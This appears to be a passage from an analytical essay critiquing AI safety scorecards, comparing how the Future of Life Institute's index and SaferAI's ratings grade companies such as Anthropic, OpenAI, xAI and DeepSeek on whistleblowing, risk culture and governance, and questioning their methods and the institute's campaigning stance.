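The institute advises giving evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older evidence, so that companies have a reason to reform. OpenAI's scandal over non-disparagement agreements broke in May 2024, a few weeks more than 24 months before the cut-off, so it counted as older evidence. This sharp boundary makes a grade sensitive to the publication date. A weight that declined gradually would avoid the problem.

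Evidence collection ended on 3 June, so the grades don't take account of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, the summer pauses in training, the resignations of Coxon and Robinson, Anthropic's decision to give METR employees desks and internal access, or the October dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni. OpenAI's C and Anthropic's B for governance therefore leave out most of the best evidence now public about either company, and the C is not a judgement of how OpenAI handled the dismissals.

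### Why xAI scored 75% for speaking up

In SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues avoided some of these problems by scoring only what each company had written in its framework. They published a quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and a company that adopted the best provision from any of the frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%.

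Three of the 65 criteria concern culture: the tone that leaders set, the company's risk culture, and its "speak-up culture". On speak-up culture, xAI scored 75%, behind Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 (both 90%) but far ahead of OpenAI (25%). xAI's score is based on two sentences. In one, xAI promises that employees can anonymously report breaches of the framework and will be protected from retaliation. In the other, it says they have whistleblower protections if they alert government agencies to imminent threats to public safety.

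The Future of Life Institute, meanwhile, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. SaferAI checked whether xAI had promised to protect people who report problems, while the institute looked for people whose job is to find problems. A company can sincerely make that promise and still employ hardly anyone to test its models for danger, so both findings can be correct. The 75% is therefore a score for a promise, although the word "culture" in the criterion's name suggests a broader measure.

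The dates and sources also differ. SaferAI scored a framework from August 2025, while the institute's evidence ran to June 2026. The institute had less evidence because xAI declined to answer its survey for the first time since the index began.

The two scorecards do conflict on whistleblowing policy, though. The institute gave xAI 0 for protecting people who report breaches of its safety framework, although xAI promised that protection in one of the sentences SaferAI quoted. xAI may have removed the sentence in a later version, or the institute's staff may have missed it. Full marks on that item would raise xAI's policy score from 1.0 to 1.5, still far behind the leaders.

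OpenAI's scores have the opposite pattern. SaferAI gave OpenAI only 25% for speak-up culture because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but contains no promise not to retaliate. The institute read OpenAI's separate policy on raising concerns and gave its provisions against retaliation 10 out of 10. As a result, SaferAI scored xAI three times as high as OpenAI on speaking up, while the institute scored xAI's policy less than a fifth as high as OpenAI's, mostly because the scorers read different documents.

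SaferAI's 50% score for xAI's risk culture has an even weaker connection to safety. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI credit for a plan to survey employees, but the example topic xAI gives is employees' predictions about future AI capabilities and benchmark results. Such a survey could be useful for planning, but it wouldn't reveal whether anyone was afraid to object to a launch.

On SaferAI's three culture criteria, xAI averaged 58% and Anthropic about 63%. If these scores were taken as measurements of culture, the two companies would look nearly alike. The criteria have little effect on SaferAI's overall scores, because culture makes up 10% of the governance dimension and governance makes up a quarter of the total. xAI's 75% for speaking up added only about 0.6 percentage points to its overall score of 16%. The culture criteria affect governance scores more. They supplied over a third of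 xAI's governance score, which was also 16%, and helped put it above Google DeepMind, which scored 12% on governance.

Promises like these are easy to make, particularly for companies that will not soon have to act on them. NVIDIA had the highest score for risk culture, 75%, for saying that it would embed "risk-aware practices" in daily work, interview its engineers about early signs of risk and hold regular safety drills. NVIDIA may deserve the score if it does all of this. Stelling and colleagues note that 16 of their 65 criteria have a top scorer outside the five leading developers. They suggest that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious documents because they face less pressure to implement them. They also acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly to improve their reputation.

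SB 53 now requires similar protections from large developers, which makes some of the promises even less informative, because a written promise may show only that a company knows what the law requires. The law also gives written commitments some force by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. How often anyone imposes those fines would be a better guide to the companies than the wording of their frameworks.

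SaferAI discloses one conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Good advice could explain that result without favouritism, because a company that knows what the examiners look for can supply it. But that would still mean expert drafting can raise a company's score substantially before anything else there changes.

### AI Lab Watch and borrowed evidence

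One researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, produced AI Lab Watch, which covered the companies' safety practices more broadly than SaferAI does. The Future of Life Institute says the site was last updated on 15 September 2025, so its scores do not cover 2026. They are still useful as a record of how a careful outsider saw the companies at that time.

SaferAI first published its own ratings in October 2024, when TIME reported that xAI had the worst result (Chow, 2024). In SaferAI's July 2026 update, xAI was still last of the five leading developers, although three smaller companies scored lower.

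The scorecards rank Anthropic and OpenAI near the top of the leading American companies and xAI near the bottom. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scorecards share material. The institute uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its safety framework domain, though its own reviewers do the grading, and it uses AI Lab Watch's list of research papers for part of its existential safety domain. If SaferAI misread a framework, the error could affect both sets of results. All the scorecards also start from what companies publish, so a company with good practices that publishes little would score badly on every one.

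### Companies with no public record

When the institute scores whistleblowing policies, it gives 0 to any item it has no information on. DeepSeek and Z.ai therefore scored 0.0 overall. Z.ai answered the institute's survey but skipped the whistleblowing questions. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel, but it scored 0.5 because it has not published the policy.

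These zeros reflect a lack of public information. DeepSeek's true score could be anywhere from 0, if it has no internal policy, to nearly 10, if it has an excellent one, so "unknown" would be a more accurate entry. Google has no public whistleblowing policy either, but it scored 5.6, mostly because it described its policy in the survey.

Publishing a policy is good practice, and the index has a separate indicator for it. Scoring an unpublished policy as a bad one therefore penalises the company twice for not publishing it.

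According to the Future of Life Institute, the reviewers disagreed about how a lack of reported retaliation should affect a company's governance grade. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were no reported incidents, which is at least better than a record of them. Both views are reasonable, but neither justifies much confidence in a grade, because there is little sign that journalists or courts would have exposed retaliation at these companies.

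All three companies got an F, which on the institute's scale means "no credible accountability framework". The grading form asked reviewers to grade each company and had no option for insufficient evidence. A reviewer who knew nothing about DeepSeek's governance would have had to use the same scale as one who knew it was terrible, and the average grade would not distinguish missing evidence from evidence of bad governance.

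Alibaba Cloud did slightly better, with a D-, although the reviewers had evidence that Alibaba retaliated against an employee. In 2021 it dismissed a woman who, after the company ignored her complaints, had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. The reviewers may have given it credit for a code of ethics that mentions reporting procedures and forbids retaliation. Z.ai has no public policy, but it also has no known case of retaliation, so we would expect a measure of how safe it is to speak up to rank it above Alibaba.

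Comparing Chinese companies with American ones is harder still, because the Chinese government regulates more of what American companies handle through voluntary policies. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules. Developers there must register algorithms and pass security assessments before offering some services to the public, and the penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A Chinese company may therefore see little reason to publish voluntary commitments. The institute concedes that it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to follow their own promises or their government's draft standards.

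However, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI, so obeying the law there is weak evidence of how a company handles a model that could help someone build a weapon. The reviewers also thought that the ratings of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. The same national law applies to all three, so it can't explain differences in their safety cultures.

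SaferAI leaves out companies whose documents are missing. This avoids a false zero, but it also means that a company can escape a bad score by publishing nothing. In a footnote, Stelling and colleagues divide the absent companies into two groups. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks but had not done so, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had never made the promise. Breaking a public commitment is some evidence about a company, and much stronger evidence than never having made one. The institute's grades for safety frameworks do not reflect this difference, since Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a D-.

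### Four editions compared

The Future of Life Institute first published the index in December 2024. For the second edition, in July 2025, six reviewers assessed seven companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the third, in December 2025, covered eight companies, five of which had answered the survey. For the fourth, published in July 2026, the institute kept 35 of the previous edition's indicators, added two and used nearly the same panel.

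| Company | Summer 2025 score | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | D | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not included | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | D | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not included | Not included | 0.33 |

The top three companies have stayed in the same order since the second edition. Across the seven companies in both summer editions, the rank correlation is 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. This consistency is good evidence of reliability, but it does little to establish validity, because a panel of mostly the same people using mostly the same indicators would repeat any earlier mistakes.

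The lower grades were less stable. Within a year, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to at least 1.0, the minimum for a D, and then fell to 0.47. A company's assumptions about danger rarely change that quickly. The reviewers may have changed how they treated missing evidence, and they had so little evidence about DeepSeek that a small change of approach could move its grade a long way.

xAI's decline has several possible causes. It stopped answering the survey, so the reviewers had less information. The institute also added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and the reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of real people, including minors. The incidents are evidence about xAI's conduct. The missing survey is evidence mainly about its willingness to cooperate with the institute, and the published score doesn't show how much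 each contributed.

### A campaigner as examiner

The Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, also campaigns on AI. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its website lists the index beside projects such as "The Pro-Human AI Declaration", under the slogan "Fighting for a human future". The institute says the index is meant to put "reputational pressure" on companies. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, used the third edition to argue that companies were pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely.

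A critic could reasonably worry that the institute has an interest in low grades. Its position also affects what it measures. One indicator gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company that takes the danger seriously but disagrees with the ban would lose marks for that opinion. Another indicator gives credit for answering the institute's own survey.

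The institute's main reply is that independent experts assign the grades. It says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw so that anyone can check a grade against it. This is a substantial safeguard, though the institute still picks the reviewers, chooses the indicators and decides what goes on the evidence sheets. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, the group that campaigns for AI regulation and helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*. Another, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Their views don't disqualify them, but a panel that included people who think these risks are exaggerated would be more persuasive to companies such as Mistral.

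Grading every company harshly would lower the scores without changing the order, but a bias towards companies that share the institute's worries could change it. That bias would probably show most in the existential safety domain. Without that domain, the other five average about 2.9 for Anthropic, 2.4 for OpenAI, 2.2 for Google DeepMind and 1.5 for Meta. These figures are approximate because the published grades give only a range for each domain score. The order of the nine companies stays the same, with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still too close to separate. SaferAI's study, which has no existential safety domain, also puts Anthropic and OpenAI first.

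The institute's opinions about superintelligence therefore don't explain why Anthropic ranks first and Mistral last. Differences in how much the companies publish could explain much of the ranking. Publishing more helps a company's score in all six domains, so removing any one domain would not show how large the effect is.
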